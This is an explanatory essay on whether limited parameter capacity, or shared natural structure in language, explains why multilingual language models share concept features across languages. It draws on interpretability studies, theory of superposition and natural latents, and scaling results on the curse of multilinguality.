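# Does limited model capacity explain why language models share concept features across languages?

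## Shared concept features, natural latents and the capacity explanation

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict text in many languages. Researchers often find that a single component inside these models responds to a concept, such as smallness, whatever the language of the text. One explanation is that the concept is a regularity in the data that any good predictor of text would learn. Another is that the model is too small to hold a separate version of the concept for each language, so it reuses one.

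In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model answered each prompt with a word for "large" in the right language. They traced the computation and divided it into an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and a language. The components for the operation and the operand were largely the same across the prompts, while those for the language differed. Of the 27 components they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

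Components can be active together without affecting the output, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the antonym components with the "synonym" components from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the components for "small" with those for "hot", again from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asks whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether there is some common core. For this prompt there is a common core, though it is slightly biased towards English, since the multilingual components for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to the others. The example is also a selected one, because the tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying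 insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes.

### Parameters, activations and features

A language model turns the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. The internal activations are the numbers that pass through the layers, and they change with the text. Capacity is how much a model can store and compute, usually measured by the number of parameters.

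A neuron, meaning a single number in a model's activations, rarely represents just one thing. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Part of the reason may be superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as plural nouns or smallness. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

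The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a direction from a large dictionary, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum toward x while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders whose dictionaries hold tens of thousands of features or more, with only hundreds active at a time. A researcher labels a feature after reading the passages that activate it most. The components in the "opposite of small" case came from a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features predict the outputs of certain layers instead of reconstructing existing activations. Neither tool reproduces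 the model perfectly, so a labelled feature is an estimate of what the network is using.

Language models are not ordinarily trained to match up translations. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90% of the text in some mixtures and 20% in others. The models were trained only to predict the next token, and text in all five languages adjusted the same parameters. Even if a sentence and its translation both appear in such a mixture, nothing marks them as a pair. Shared features need explaining because models still come to treat meanings alike across languages "even without explicit parallel supervision" (Zhou and Salhan, 2025, *Linguistic Universals*).

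A shared feature responds to the same concept in several languages, and features can be shared to different degrees. Harrasse and colleagues measure this by counting how many text sequences in each language activate a feature and computing the entropy of that distribution, scaled from 0 for a feature that fires in only one language to 1 for a feature that fires equally in all five languages they study. Models also contain features that fire mostly or only in one language, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) focuses on finding them.

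Cross-lingual alignment is a broader term, meaning the degree to which translations get similar or matchable internal representations. One way to measure it is to list the features that a paragraph and its translation each activate, then divide the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Lindsey and colleagues do this and compare the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. But a model could also be well aligned without any shared features. It could keep its English and French concepts in two separate regions with the same internal layout, so that one fixed rotation maps each English concept onto its French counterpart.

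### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that is not observed directly but helps explain the observed data. *Natural Latents* (2025) defines a latent as natural if it meets two conditions for a given division of the data into parts. Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another once the latent is known, and redundancy means that any single part is enough to work out the latent.

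Take a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time, and suppose that someone rolls it a hundred times and then a hundred times more. An observer who does not know the loading and sees 35 sixes in the first batch will expect a similar number in the second, so the batches carry information about each other. An observer who already knows the loading learns nothing about the second batch from the first. That is mediation, and with Λ for the loading and X₁ and X₂ for the batches it reads

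P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Either batch alone also gives a reasonable estimate of the loading, which is redundancy. The redundancy is only approximate, because an estimate from a hundred rolls has an error of several percentage points, but the theory allows for approximate redundancy.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete list of the first hundred results satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. A constant, such as the number seven, can be recovered from any batch but carries no information about either. Meeting both conditions is much harder, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses the die to show what follows when a variable does. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a biased die. Bob has a large neural network that makes the same predictions, but its internals are tangled and unfamiliar. Any variable in Bob's network that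 mediates between the batches must contain the bias, perhaps along with other things, and any variable that can be estimated well from either batch contains nothing beyond the bias. A variable with both properties is therefore the bias itself, up to relabelling and a margin of error, and Alice can conclude this without knowing anything else about how the network works.

Natural latents appeal to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users and developers intend (no relation to cross-lingual alignment). Human goals concern things like friends and trees, and hardly ever the positions of particles. To check or steer what a network is pursuing, an overseer has to find the network's versions of such concepts, and in principle it might have none. If the human concept and the network's feature are both natural latents over the same parts of the world, a translation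 between them is guaranteed. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth developed, is the wider claim that many different cognitive systems learn the same summaries of the world. AISafety.info's *what is the natural abstractions hypothesis* says that if the hypothesis is true, alignment "could be dramatically simplified", because even a very powerful AI would work with concepts that humans can understand. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of the research programme, proposes searching an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirecting the system towards it.

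Shared features give this hope some support, but less than they seem to. English and Chinese text have few tokens in common, yet training on both can produce one feature for smallness. Harrasse and colleagues take such shared representations as some support for the "Platonic" hypothesis that models converge towards common representations of what underlies their data. A feature that fires on "small", "petit" and "小" has something like the redundancy in the definition of a natural latent, because text in any of the languages is enough to set it. But its firing gives no information about mediation, which would require a passage and its translation to be independent once the feature's value is known. The two plainly share far more than a mention of smallness, so the feature could at most be one piece of a larger natural latent.

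Wentworth seems wary of this type of evidence. In *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked whether a paper on matching the text representations of different models supported the hypothesis. Wentworth apparently replied that it did in a technical sense, but advised treating it as "probably irrelevant". The stated concern was that authors of machine-learning papers tend not to be measuring what they think they are. That concern also applies to studies of languages within one model, although the paper in question compared separate models.

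### The capacity explanation

The rival account is that models share features because sharing takes fewer parameters. Suppose that the machinery for handling one concept takes c parameters, and that connecting a language to existing machinery takes a tenth of that. For twenty languages, separate copies take 20c parameters, while a single copy with twenty connections takes 3c. These figures are invented, but the saving grows with the number of languages as long as connecting a language takes fewer parameters than duplicating the machinery. Training reduces prediction error with whatever parameters there are, and a parameter used for a second copy of smallness could have reduced error elsewhere. The resulting push towards reuse is capacity pressure. Brinkmann and colleagues state the premise that learning one abstraction that applies across languages is more parameter-efficient than learning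 the same grammatical feature again for each.

In its strongest form, the capacity explanation doesn't depend on what the concept is. Merging frees parameters, so a model could merge any pattern that recurs in the text of two languages, including accidents of web page layout. The number of shared features would then mainly reflect how limited the model's capacity was, and would be little evidence about whether smallness is a natural way of dividing up the world. The explanation also predicts that a model with ample parameters, trained the same way on the same text, would keep a separate copy for each language. This prediction is testable, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's report that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model does.

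There is little doubt that model capacity can be scarce. When developers add more and more languages to a model of fixed size, its performance on each language eventually falls, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Training on one language can improve performance on another (positive transfer) or reduce it (interference), and performance falls when interference outweighs transfer. Researchers usually attribute this to languages competing for parameters. If they are right, multilingual models are under the kind of pressure that the capacity explanation requires. This would not show that the pressure produces the shared features, because a model short of parameters could also use fewer of them by handling some languages badly. The falling scores suggest that models do this to some extent.

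### Three separate questions

People in this debate tend to confuse three questions: why a model keeps one copy of a concept when it might have kept several, why one copy can serve many languages, and whether that copy is a natural latent. *three kinds of ontological foundations* makes a similar distinction between reasons for favouring some concepts over others, which may lie in the structure of trained minds, in the structure of the environment, or in a guarantee that the concepts will translate into another agent's terms.

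Limited capacity is one of several competing explanations for why a model has one copy of a concept feature rather than one per language. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on English may first form robust abstractions in English, which then make other languages easier to learn, whereas a model trained on a balanced mixture might start with language-specific abstractions that never merge. On this account, the number of copies depends on the order of learning, and a model with spare parameters could still end up with one.

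Whether one feature can serve many languages depends on the data, because limited capacity cannot create a pattern that the languages do not share. If French and Chinese writers used their words for size in wholly unrelated ways, a small model that used one feature for both would predict both languages worse, and training would push against sharing the feature. So even if limited capacity were the whole reason for sharing, successful sharing would still be evidence that the languages have some structure in common. That structure might come from the world or from the habits of people who write for the web, and sharing alone does not show which.

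The capacity explanation and the natural abstraction hypothesis can also both be true. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme, points out that cognitive systems have to abstract because they are much smaller than the universe. The hypothesis is about which abstractions they arrive at. Limited capacity may be part of what drives a system to a natural latent, and if so, showing that a model's capacity was limited would not be evidence against the latent.

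Whether a feature is a natural latent depends on the information it carries, not on how many copies the model has. *The Plan* acknowledges that the theory explains much more about what information has to be passed around than about how to represent it. A model with separate smallness features for English and French could have a natural latent in each if both met the two conditions over the same parts of the data, and each feature would then encode the other. A single shared feature could also fail mediation and so not be a natural latent.

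## What limited capacity predicts in theory

Dufter and Schütze (2020) stated the capacity explanation early and plainly in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*. They studied multilingual BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. They proposed that the model represents translations similarly because it has few parameters and must use them efficiently. They contrasted it with a severely overparameterized model, which has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training data and so could model each language separately.

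The argument is that a model has finite parameters, separate copies of a concept use more of them than one copy does, and training favors using fewer, so the copies merge. The first two claims are true, though how many more parameters separate copies use depends on what the model is copying. The claim about training is the weak one.

### What separate copies cost

The capacity a model uses is easiest to measure for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how much information each fact carried. For instance, a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possible dates carries about 16 bits. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, mostly in different wordings, the models stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter, across many network sizes and shapes. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

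Suppose a model has to store 125 million facts of 16 bits each, or 2 billion bits in total, and all of these facts appear in texts in ten languages.

| Arrangement | Exposures to each fact, per copy | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for all ten languages | 1,000 | 2 | 1 billion |
| Ten copies, with ten times as much text | 1,000 | 2 | 10 billion |
| Ten copies, with the same text as the single copy | 100 | 1 | 20 billion |

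The last row is the worst because separate copies divide the data as well as the parameters. If a fact appears 100 times in each of ten languages, a shared copy gets all 1,000 exposures, while each separate copy gets only 100.

A shared copy also needs a connection to every language, but these connections take few parameters. Linking 100,000 words to 100,000 shared concepts takes about 17 bits per word. At 2 bits per parameter, that is under a million parameters per language and under 10 million for all ten, or less than 1% of the parameters needed to store the facts. Sharing saves fewer parameters if the names of people and places also differ unpredictably between languages, because each name then needs its own link.

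The figure of 2 bits dates from 2024, and other measurements differ. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data and found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a family of small networks, and found about 0.78. At these two figures, the single copy would need between 0.6 and 2.5 billion parameters. Ten copies would still need ten times as many parameters as one, so a model with 7 billion parameters could not hold them at 2 bits per parameter but just could at 3.6.

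Today's largest models seem to have room for duplicates. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Ten separate stores of that size would take 70 billion parameters, and the largest downloadable models have more than a trillion. But these models are still short of room for facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. A duplicate therefore probably always displaces something, but in a large model it displaces very obscure facts, which hardly affect the average prediction error. Capacity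 pressure should therefore weaken as models grow but never quite disappear.

None of this measures how much capacity a concept such as smallness takes up, since it is more a way of processing text than an item to recall. Storing it once for all languages may save much less capacity than storing an encyclopedia once.

### Whether training rewards the saving

Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures the prediction error on a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This calculation does not include the number of parameters in use. A second copy of the feature for smallness therefore has no disadvantage in training unless its parameters could have reduced the error elsewhere. Even then, the two copies will merge only if a series of small steps can turn them into one, with each step reducing the error.

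Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove a simple version of the capacity explanation in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*. Their model has a shared layer with r dimensions, followed by a separate output for each of k tasks. Each task is to fit a linear function, which needs only one dimension. If r is at least k, there is a best solution in which each task has the same solution as if it were trained alone, and nothing transfers between tasks. If r is smaller than k, the tasks have to share dimensions. Wu and colleagues conclude that transfer requires limiting the size of the shared layer.

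Their proof shows that a separate solution exists, but not that training finds it. When two tasks are identical, a solution that uses one dimension for both has exactly the same error as one that uses two, so the error alone gives training no reason to prefer either. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) reports that, in networks that learn from several datasets at once, greater capacity led to less interference and more positive transfer, though each further increase in capacity brought a smaller gain. This result fits poorly with the expectation that spare capacity ends transfer, but transfer is measured by performance, and tasks can help each other without having identical features.

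Developers often train models with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. This amounts to a penalty on the sum of the parameters' squares, not on their number. If one parameter of size w serves two languages, it adds w² to the penalty, whereas two copies of it add 2w². The penalty therefore favours sharing in a model of any size, and even a model with billions of unused parameters might merge its copies.

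### Why parameters run short before dimensions

Capacity can also mean the number of dimensions in a model's activations, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. If every feature needed its own dimension, a model with 4,000 dimensions could have only 4,000 features at a given layer, and separate features for the same concept in ten languages would use ten of those dimensions instead of one. Superposition removes most of this constraint by letting a model represent more features than it has dimensions.

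In *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, in directions that partly overlapped. Because of this overlap, each active feature also produces a faint false signal for its neighbours. If only a few features are active at once, the sum of these signals is usually small, and the network can filter most of them out.

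It is still uncertain how much large language models use superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of models, calls it "a hypothesis, not an established fact" for them. They very likely use it to some extent, though. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that they have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

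A model has to compute features as well as store them. For example, it has to work out from the text whether smallness is present, and then use the result. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that carry out logical operations on features in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives the minimum number of neurons and parameters such operations need, for example when a network has to detect that both features in a pair are active. Computing m features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters, whereas representing them can take as few as log m neurons, up to a constant factor.

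Suppose a model has a million features and gives each of them ten copies, one per language. Ignoring the constants, the number of dimensions it needs to represent them rises by about 17%. The minimum number of neurons needed to compute them rises by a factor of 3.4, and the minimum number of parameters by a factor of nearly 12. A model can easily find separate directions for "small", "petit" and "小", but recognising smallness and acting on it separately in each language takes many more parameters. These bounds are for simple logical operations, so the ratios may not carry over to a language model, but they suggest that if a model is short of capacity, it will be short of parameters.

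### The log L theorem

In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) ask how many dimensions a model needs to represent L languages well. They start from a reference space with a vector for each concept and compare vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A multilingual space has a separate vector for each concept in each language, and they call it perfect if it meets three conditions.

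Monolingual structure means that each language keeps the order of similarities in the reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", then "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "Bellen". Cross-lingual alignment means that a word is closer to each of its translations than to a word for any other concept in any language, so "Hund" must be closer to "dog" than to "Katze". Non-degeneracy means that any two vectors must be at least a fixed distance apart. Without this condition, a model could put "dog" and "Hund" at the same point, which would satisfy the other two conditions but make the two languages indistinguishable.

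Bafna and colleagues construct a space that meets all three. They take the vector z for the concept, attach a second vector u for the language, and rescale the result to length 1. If z and u both have length 1, the similarity of concept c in language ℓ to concept d in language m is

cos(x_cℓ, x_dm) = ½ [cos(z_c, z_d) + cos(u_ℓ, u_m)].

Within one language the second term is always 1, so every similarity in the reference space is halved and raised by the same amount, which preserves the order. Alignment requires the language vectors to be more alike than any two different concepts are. Suppose that different concepts always have a cosine below 0.9, and that different languages have a cosine between 0.9 and 0.99. "Dog" and "Hund" then have a similarity of at least ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95, while "dog" and "cat", both English, have a similarity below ½(0.9 + 1) = 0.95. The languages remain distinguishable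 because no two language vectors coincide.

The number of extra dimensions needed for the language vectors grows as log L, where L is the number of languages. The vectors are points on a sphere, and each must have a small patch of the surface to itself. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of patches that fit by roughly the same factor, so doubling the number of languages adds only a fixed number of dimensions. No arrangement can avoid this growth, because the L versions of any one concept must also keep a fixed distance from one another.

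Logarithmic growth can still involve a large constant, so Bafna and colleagues also prove that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, about as many as there are in the world. They give all the language vectors the same value in one coordinate, which makes them similar, and fill the other 29 at random so that they remain distinct. The chance that a given pair's similarity falls outside the range of 0.9 to 0.99 is about 3.3 in 100 million. With about 24.5 million pairs, the chance that at least one fails is at most 82%, so some random draws must succeed and a suitable arrangement exists.

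The construction, with its separate parts for concept and language, resembles what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a shortage of dimensions is a poor explanation for sharing, because although the theorem shows that sharing takes few dimensions, keeping languages separate may take few as well. If every language had its own nearly perpendicular directions for m concepts, the model would have to represent L × m features. By the estimate for superposition, the number of dimensions would grow as log m + log L, so the extra dimensions needed would again be of order log L. Such a model would fail the alignment condition, but training to predict text does not impose that condition.

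The theorem also assumes that every language has the same concepts, related in the same ways. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that languages may have concepts of their own, or relate the same concepts differently, which would require more dimensions. The calculation leaves out the parameters that turn "Hund" into a shared vector and that vector back into a German word. It also leaves out training, which may never reach the arrangement even though it exists. In the small models that Bafna and colleagues trained, adding languages degraded the structure under some conditions but not others.

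### Sharing without a shortage

Models may share features because shared features are quicker to learn. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed a network with several input domains and several output domains, which here can stand for languages. The network has to learn the same mapping from every input domain to every output domain. It could use a separate pathway for each pair of input and output domains, or send all the pairs through one hidden layer. Both solutions bring the training error to zero.

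Shared pathways learn faster than dedicated ones. Other things being equal, a pathway's hidden layer learns at a rate proportional to the number of routes that run through it. Ten input and ten output domains make 100 routes, so a fully shared hidden layer learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated one. Both kinds of pathway learn from the same error, so once the shared pathway has removed it, the dedicated pathways have nothing left to learn from. Saxe and colleagues found that the resulting shared representation held no information about which domain an input came from, much as a shared feature for smallness would be the same for English and French text.

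This race does not depend on a shortage of parameters. Saxe and colleagues also varied the size of the random initial weights while keeping the architecture and data the same. Small initial weights led to one shared representation and large ones to a separate representation for each domain, and the training error went to zero in both cases. Capacity alone cannot explain why one network shared its features and the other did not.

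It is unclear how well this applies to language models. The network was linear apart from gates that opened and closed its pathways. Saxe and colleagues set those gates by hand, whereas a language model has to learn to use the same pathway for a French and an English passage. The network also learned the shared solution reliably only when training covered about 40% of the possible routes.

Another possibility is that good models tend to end up with similar representations whatever their size. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a common statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they find each item's nearest neighbours in both models and measure how much the two lists overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations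 more like each other's. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of vision models.

Huh and colleagues offer three arguments for why different models should develop similar representations. The first is that every task rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for a model that has to do many tasks. The second, their capacity argument, is that if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to reach it, and two models that reach it will match. The third is that although a large model could fit its data in many convoluted ways, neural networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. Their capacity argument is the reverse of Dufter and Schütze's, because it implies that larger models should have more in common.

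They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world where every event corresponds to exactly one observation of each type, say one image and one caption. A certain class of learners then measures the similarity of two observations a and b by their pointwise mutual information,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which compares how often the two occur close together with how often they would do so by chance. If "small" turns up near "mouse" four times as often as chance, and "petit" near "souris" likewise, the similarity is log 4 in both languages. Two learners that never saw each other's data would arrive at the same number. Real languages do not match event for event, so for them the proof is only suggestive.

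The evidence for convergence is also modest so far. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects real differences between the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

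Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains why representations of different languages would match better than why they would merge into one. The English and French parts of a large model could converge on the same layout and still be separate. Of Huh and colleagues' arguments, the simplicity argument comes closest to explaining why a model would keep only one copy, since a network with one copy is simpler than one with two.

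### Lossless and forced merging

Whether limited capacity and natural latents are competing explanations depends on what the model merges. To the extent that English and French writers use "small" and "petit" in the same way, merging is lossless: a model can use one feature for both words and predict both languages as well as before. But French speakers use *savoir* for knowing a fact and *connaître* for knowing a person or a place, so a model with only one feature for knowing will often predict the French verb less accurately. If the model merges these two meanings because it has no room for both, the merging is forced.

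Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, makes the distinction quantitative. In this work capacity means the amount of information that a shared representation Z carries about the input, not a number of parameters. If its limit is C, and Y₁ to Y_T are the correct answers to T tasks, then

I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC.

The left side adds up the information that Z gives about each answer. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap and is zero if they are independent. Suppose ten tasks each need 5 bits. If the answers are independent, TC is 0 and Z needs a capacity of 50 bits. If they are identical, TC is 45 and Z needs only 5 bits, because the same 5 bits serve every task. If they partly overlap, Z needs 50 − TC bits, and with less capacity it can't hold everything the ten tasks need.

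Khan also gives an exact version, in which the left side equals I(Z; Y₁, …, Y_T) + TC − Δ, where Δ is the dependence between the answers that remains once Z is known. Δ is zero exactly when the answers are independent given Z, which is the mediation condition in the definition of a natural latent. A representation therefore gets the full benefit of the overlap only if it mediates. This suggests that a system that uses scarce capacity well will tend to find mediating variables. The parallel with language models is loose, because Khan's tasks all start from the same input, whereas a language model usually has either the French passage or the English one.

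Limited capacity may also help strip extra information from such variables. A natural latent, where one exists, is the smallest possible mediator, but a system with unlimited capacity could store any amount of extra information alongside it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly argues that energy limits could help networks converge by removing superfluous activity, though it names task diversity as the main cause of convergence.

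Limited capacity and natural latents therefore differ as explanations only when a merger is forced. Take a passage about knowing a person, together with its translation. Even after the value of a merged feature for "know" is fixed, the two passages still share information about which kind of knowing they describe. The feature fails to mediate even for the meaning of the verb, so it is a product of the shortage and not a natural latent. With more parameters, the model should split the feature and predict better. If the merger is lossless, the model has no such reason to split it. A shared feature in one small model could be of either type, which is why comparisons across model sizes matter.

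### Four predictions

On the pure capacity account, a shortage of parameters is the only reason why models share features. It makes four predictions.

1. Sharing falls as a model grows while its training data stay the same. The data have to be fixed, because developers usually train larger models on more text, and the additional text brings more facts that compete for the additional parameters. Huh and colleagues' arguments point the other way. The learning race gives no reason for sharing to fall, provided that the larger model also starts from small weights.

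2. Sharing rises as developers add languages to a model of fixed size. Each new language makes separate copies more expensive and leaves fewer parameters for each. This is a weaker test, since a common feature also learns from more text when there are more languages, and the learning race would then favour it more strongly. If adding languages made sharing fall, however, the capacity account would be in trouble.

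3. Exact copies of a language merge most readily. Researchers can clone a language by giving every token in its text a new identity and changing nothing else. The two versions have all their structure in common, so a merger saves as much as possible and loses nothing. The other explanations also predict a merger here. The informative result would be a small model that kept the clones apart, because a model that does not merge two identical languages under pressure can hardly be merging English and Chinese because of it.

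4. Separately trained models have no reason to match. A feature in one model saves no parameters in another, so there is nothing to gain from agreement between a model trained only on English and a model trained only on Chinese. The exception is that each model has to compress its own data, and if the two bodies of text have the same regularities, the most compact descriptions of them may be alike. In that case the match should get weaker as the models get larger and have less need to compress.

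## How performance and alignment change as languages are added

If capacity pressure makes models share features, then adding languages to a model of fixed size should increase both the pressure and the sharing. Researchers have studied the pressure far more than the sharing, usually by measuring how well a model performs in each language. Performance falls as languages are added, but by much less than it would if every language needed its own parameters, and part of the fall comes from giving each language less training text. The few measurements of alignment between languages show no steady rise with the number of languages.

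### How the curse got its name

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, trained a single model to translate between English and 102 other languages, using 25 billion sentence pairs. They compared it with models that each handled one language pair, most of them about as large as the shared model. They measured quality in BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. For translation into English, the 25 languages with the most data scored 37.6 with their own models and 33.9 with the shared one, while the 25 with the least data rose from 21.6 to 27.0. Languages with little data gained more from transfer than they lost to interference, while languages with plenty of data lost more than they gained.

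Translation quality also fell as models covered more languages. Arivazhagan and colleagues trained models on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages and tested all of them on the same ten. Scores dropped for all ten, most of all for languages with much or moderate data. More parameters could help, depending on whether they made the model deeper or wider. For translation from English into the 25 languages with the most data, a model with 400 million parameters scored 28.0. Of two models with 1.3 billion parameters, the deeper one scored 29.5 and the wider one only 28.4. On the languages with the least data, the wider model did worse than the small one. The number of parameters is therefore an imperfect measure of capacity, even among models of the same general design.

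In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues found the same pattern in language models and named it the curse of multilinguality. The paper introduced XLM-R, a Facebook model that learned to fill in missing words in 100 languages. In preliminary experiments, they trained smaller models on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether each could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for Swahili and Urdu. Accuracy then declined, and the average fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. In the main version of this test, a model learns the task from English examples and then performs it in other languages, so a falling score could reflect weaker alignment, a weaker grasp of each language, or both.

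Conneau and colleagues then widened the models as they added languages, from 768 dimensions for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model did not. They attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, since the same 150,000 tokens had to cover every language. In another comparison, using only 100-language models, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%. So part of the curse came from having too few vocabulary tokens, which sharing concept features would not fix.

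### What additional text does to small models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models, with at most 45 million parameters, in 252 languages. They trained each multilingual model on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of one target language, plus 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. The target-language text stayed the same when they added the other languages, so a reduction in that text can't explain any harm. They measured the effect of the added languages by estimating how much more or less target-language text would have had the same effect.

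Performance improved in target languages with only 1 million tokens of text. In the best case, with similar languages added and the largest models, the benefit was like having 33% more text in the target language. The benefit fell to 22% with dissimilar languages and to 12% in the smallest models. Performance worsened in every case for target languages with 1 billion tokens. Adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt the largest models as much as removing 63% of the target-language text, and the smallest models as much as removing 88%.

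Chang and colleagues attribute the losses to limited capacity, which is consistent with the smallest models losing the most. But some of the difference between model sizes may come from measuring losses as equivalent cuts in training text. Once a very small model has a lot of text, adding more improves it little, so even a slight rise in its prediction error corresponds to a large cut in text.

Among target languages with plenty of text, adding similar languages hurt scores slightly more than adding dissimilar ones. This result is more awkward for the capacity explanation, because similar languages have more in common for a model to merge and so should take less capacity to add. Perhaps models this small fail to exploit the overlap, or confuse similar patterns more easily.

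Chang and colleagues always added ten languages, so their study shows the effect of more text in other languages but gives little evidence about the effect of more languages.

### A scaling law for the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) varied the number of languages itself in *ATLAS*, which draws on 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To study the curse, they trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each, and combined the results with those of models for one or two languages. They then fitted this formula:

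L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss on a target language, meaning the model's average error in predicting the next token. K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the target language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is not perfectly predictable. The term with N is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss from limited text. A and B set how large these two losses are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the text grow. When K is 1, the formula becomes a standard scaling law for a single-language model.

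Longpre and colleagues found that the exponent φ was 0.11. Because it is positive, adding languages increases the loss from limited model size, as the curse of multilinguality would suggest. The exponent ψ was −0.04, which means that adding languages reduces the loss from limited text, because text in other languages partly makes up for what is missing in the target language. Their formula accounted for at least 87% of the variation in loss.

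When a model goes from 1 language to 50 while N and D stay the same, the loss from limited size is multiplied by 50^0.11, or about 1.54. The loss from limited text is multiplied by 50^−0.04, or about 0.86. Which effect is larger depends on whether the model was initially short of parameters or of text.

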